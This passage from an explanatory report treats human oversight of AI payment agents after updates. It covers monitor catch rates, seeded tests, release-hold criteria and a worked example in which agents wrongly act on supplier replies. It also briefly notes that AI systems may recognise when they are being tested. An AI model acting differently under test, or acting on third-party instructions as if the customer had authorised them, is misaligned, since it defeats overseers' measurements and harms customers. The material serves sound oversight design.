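People who work with an AI system gradually learn when it makes mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge misleading. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average, so players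 could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% and removed old errors without adding new ones. They did better than players whose Marvin never changed. Others got an equally accurate update that introduced new kinds of error. They did worse than players with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

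Players found out the result of every decision, so they could correct their mistaken trust fairly quickly. They had also seen Marvin make about 15 mistakes before the update. The invented team's nine harmful flags a day are spread over 39 shifts, so a reviewer sees about one a week. If the agents change every three weeks, a reviewer sees only three or four between updates, and one who releases a harmful flag may never learn of the mistake.

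There is some evidence that people can adapt. In the experiments in *Learning to Trust* (2026), people made steadily better use of an AI's confidence ratings, whether it was overconfident, underconfident, or more confident when it was more likely to be wrong. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in an AI after an update made it worse. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyses an earlier experiment, tries to distinguish real learning from inertia in what people expect of an AI. A company needs to make a similar distinction, because a reviewer may not have noticed the change, or may know about it and still release flags out of habit. A briefing would help the first reviewer, but the second probably needs practice or a different screen.

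*Assessing Policy Updates* also cites a finding that just telling users about an update can help repair their trust after a failure. But more trust is not necessarily better for an oversight team, and a notice such as "the agents have been upgraded" might even make reviewers less careful. The notice should list the new kinds of mistakes, and the company should use its seeded flags to give reviewers experience with them. At 40 a day, each reviewer would see about 15 in three weeks, roughly the number of mistakes Marvin made before the update. Reviewers should learn the correct answer after each one.

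The company can also try to reduce new errors. Bansal and colleagues retrained their classifiers with an extra penalty for getting something wrong that the old version had got right. This made updates more compatible. The loss of performance was small up to a point, but could be larger when compatibility was very high. The company could do this with its monitor if it trains the monitor itself, but probably not with a model it rents from a developer.

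### Other industries change too

A safety engineer could fairly object that no industry has ever had a perfectly stable work domain. Nuclear plants replace their control systems, airlines buy new aircraft, and software companies change their products every day. In *Learning Organizations for Nuclear Safety*, Wahlström, Wilpert and colleagues describe European plants in the early 2000s that were simultaneously coping with competition, ageing staff, new information technology and mergers. They warned that during rapid change even minor problems could set off a chain of events that reduced safety. Military and emergency teams face conditions that shift from hour to hour, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* notes that opponents may create such conditions deliberately.

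Resilience engineering is the strongest form of this reply, because its founders designed it for events that nobody planned for. It grew out of a 2004 symposium in Sweden and studies how people and organisations cope with such events. David Woods, one of its founders, distinguishes robustness, the ability to handle problems that designers foresaw, from resilience, the ability to stretch and adapt when they did not. Erik Hollnagel, another founder, says an organisation needs to be able to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. Researchers have studied power plants, aviation, hospitals and software operations. They study ordinary successful work as well as accidents, since the same habits can lead to both.

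This reply works well for unfamiliar tasks and unknown types of failure. An analyst cannot list every mistake that next month's agents will make, but the company can keep spare reviewers, let anyone report a strange pattern directly to an engineer, and authorise the duty manager to halt payments without knowing the cause. Woods also writes that complex systems often fail when people keep relying on behaviour that worked before conditions changed, as the reviewer did in trusting a familiar supplier's name.

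This approach works less well for training. In resilience engineering, experts are valuable largely because they have dealt with earlier failures. An update to the AI system makes part of that experience misleading, and the experts may be the last to doubt it. Their general skills, such as knowing when to phone the customer, should still be useful.

Resilience engineering does not solve the problem of outdated error statistics. The monitor's catch rate from last month may be wrong this month, however adaptable the reviewers are, and the company can learn the new rate only by measuring it. Experience with reactors and aircraft also offers little guidance on supervising a system that may recognise when it is being tested.

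Another difficulty is that people can adapt to a surprise only if they notice it. When a website goes down, customers complain within minutes, but a payment that a reviewer wrongly released looks like any other until the customer checks the account. Frequent software updates are therefore a less reassuring precedent than they seem. The invented company needs the flexibility that resilience engineering recommends, but it also needs regular measurement so that people know when to adapt.

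### What to redo after a change

The company does not need to repeat its whole analysis every few weeks, because the parts that go out of date are mainly those that describe the agents' behaviour.

| Part of the design | When to redo it |
|---|---|
| Purposes and harms to prevent | The company takes on a new kind of work, or the law changes |
| Authority to block, suspend and halt | The organisation changes, or the agents can do damage faster than the named person can act |
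| Work domain table and STPA control structure | The agents gain a permission, a tool or a new source of instructions |
| Types of failure | Every new version of the agents or the monitor |
| Monitor's catch rate | Every new version of the agents or the monitor |
| Reviewers' miss rate | A new version changes what reviewers have to check, or seeded tests show a fall |
| Number of reviewers and surge threshold | The number of flags or the time per flag changes by a tenth or more |
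| Training | A rule that reviewers rely on is no longer true |

The head of engineering should send the head of compliance a list of changes before each release. The list should include new models, new instructions to the agents and new types of document the agents read. New instructions or document types can change the agents' behaviour even when the model's version number stays the same.

A developer might alter a rented model without telling its customers. AI models can also start to fail when the cases they process differ from their training data, which researchers call distribution shift. This could happen when a large new customer's invoices follow an unusual format. The company should therefore run a fixed set of test cases through the agents and the monitor every week. If the results change by more than chance would explain, it should follow the same procedure as for an announced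 update.

It also helps to keep a single list of the figures and assumptions the design depends on, such as "reviewers catch 80% of harmful flags" or "agents take account numbers only from the customer's records". Each entry should name the person responsible for it and the version of the agents on which it was last checked. Managers should treat an entry as a guess if nobody has checked it since the agents were last updated.

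Sometimes the company should change the design instead of updating it again. Wahlström and colleagues describe "double-loop learning", in which an organisation changes its methods and ways of thinking as well as its everyday practices. Suppose three updates to the AI system in a row make the reviewers' advice about account numbers out of date. Instead of writing a fourth version, which would be ordinary learning, the company would ask why reviewers need to know the agents' habits at all, and perhaps have the payment system confirm every new account number with the customer.

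Managers and engineers need the updated training too. The NRC requires nuclear plants to train shift supervisors and maintenance staff systematically, as well as operators. A duty manager who has not heard about an update may misread the first surge it causes.

### When a release should wait

The head of compliance should be able to hold a release if any of these is true:

- The monitor catches less than the original 90% of harmful test actions.
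- The monitor and reviewers together would stop fewer harmful actions than the company has agreed to accept.
- The expected flags would leave the team too little spare capacity for a surge.
- The agents have gained a permission that nobody has analysed.
- The new version makes a kind of mistake that reviewers have not practised finding.

If the current version has a dangerous fault that the new one repairs, delaying the release leaves customers exposed. The company should then either halt the affected type of action or release the new version with tighter permissions and lower payment limits until the tests are complete. It should record the reason and an end date so that the exception does not become routine.

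### One update in the invented deployment

Suppose a new version of the company's agents can resolve unclear invoices by itself. If an invoice has no reference number or gives the wrong total, the agent writes to the supplier and acts on the reply. The old version left such invoices for the customer.

On the first day, the head of engineering lists the changes. The agents could already send messages and make payments, so their permission list stays the same. The purposes, the four harms in the task statement and everyone's authority don't change either. But suppliers' replies are a new source of instructions, so the analyst adds them to the work domain table and the control structure. This reveals a new type of failure, in which an agent treats a supplier's reply as if the customer had authorised it. The reviewers' list of working rules includes "a message from a supplier we know is reliable",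 which is now dangerous.

Over the next three days, compliance staff test the new version in a copy of the software. They give the monitor 200 harmful actions of familiar kinds and 100 of the new kind, in which the agent wrongly relies on a reply. They also mix 100 flags of the new kind and 100 harmless flags that involve replies into the reviewers' real ones. The analysts guess that three of the ten harmful actions a day will be of the new kind.

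| Measure | Current version | New version, first test | New version, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's catch rate, familiar harm | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Monitor's catch rate, harm involving replies | Does not arise | 60% | 91% |
| Reviewers' catch rate, familiar harm | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reviewers' catch rate, harm involving replies | Does not arise | 50% | 78% |
| Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 a day | 7.2 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

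The middle column is the sum of two parts. The team stops 7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 5.0, of the familiar harmful actions and 3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.9, of the new ones. The monitor's overall catch rate is 81%, so the release has to wait. The result depends on the analysts' guess about the share of harmful actions that are new. If that share were six in ten, the team would stop only 4.7 harmful actions a day.

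The engineers spend four days on repairs. They give the monitor access to the suppliers' replies and add a line to the reviewers' screen showing whether an instruction came from the customer or someone else. Reviewers get a one-page notice and half an hour's practice. Compliance staff then repeat the test over two days with new cases, because the engineers have seen the old ones.

The right-hand column shows that the team is back to 7.2. The guess about the mix of harms now hardly matters, because the team does about as well on the new kind as on the familiar ones. Reviewers wrongly block 9 of the 100 harmless flags that involve replies, up from 5 in the first test. But their sensitivity, d′, has risen from about 1.6 to 2.1, which means they are better at telling harmful flags from harmless ones, not just blocking more of everything. With only 100 cases, the monitor's true catch rate for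 the new kind could be as low as about 84%, so the company keeps testing it after the release.

The workload is a less obvious problem. The tests suggest that the new version will produce 2,200 flags a day, or about 92 an hour, and that each will take four and a half minutes to review. Eight reviewers could keep the average wait to about two and a half minutes, but they could clear only about 107 flags an hour instead of 120, and the surge threshold would have to fall to match. Chance alone would push normal traffic past 107 an hour on most days, so the duty manager would soon learn to ignore the warning.

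A ninth reviewer on duty would bring the team's capacity back to 120 an hour. That takes 44 shifts a day instead of 39, or about seven more employees, and the company cannot hire and train them in two weeks. It therefore limits the new version to half of its customers until the new employees are ready. With that limit, the threshold would be about 112, and ordinary variation would seldom reach it.

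A tenth of the customers get the new version first, for a week, and each flag shows which version produced it. About seven harmful actions will occur among these customers in that time, far too few to measure a miss rate. The trial is still useful for checking the workload and finding failures that nobody thought to test for. If something goes wrong, the engineers can restore the old version for those customers.

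The procedure takes about two and a half weeks, from the list of changes to the end of the trial. If the company installed a new version every three weeks, its reviewers would have only a few days of settled work between updates. It would do better to install every second or third version and apply urgent repairs separately. A one-point gain on a general index, like Neon's over Carbon, would rarely justify making 55 reviewers learn to recognize a new set of mistakes.
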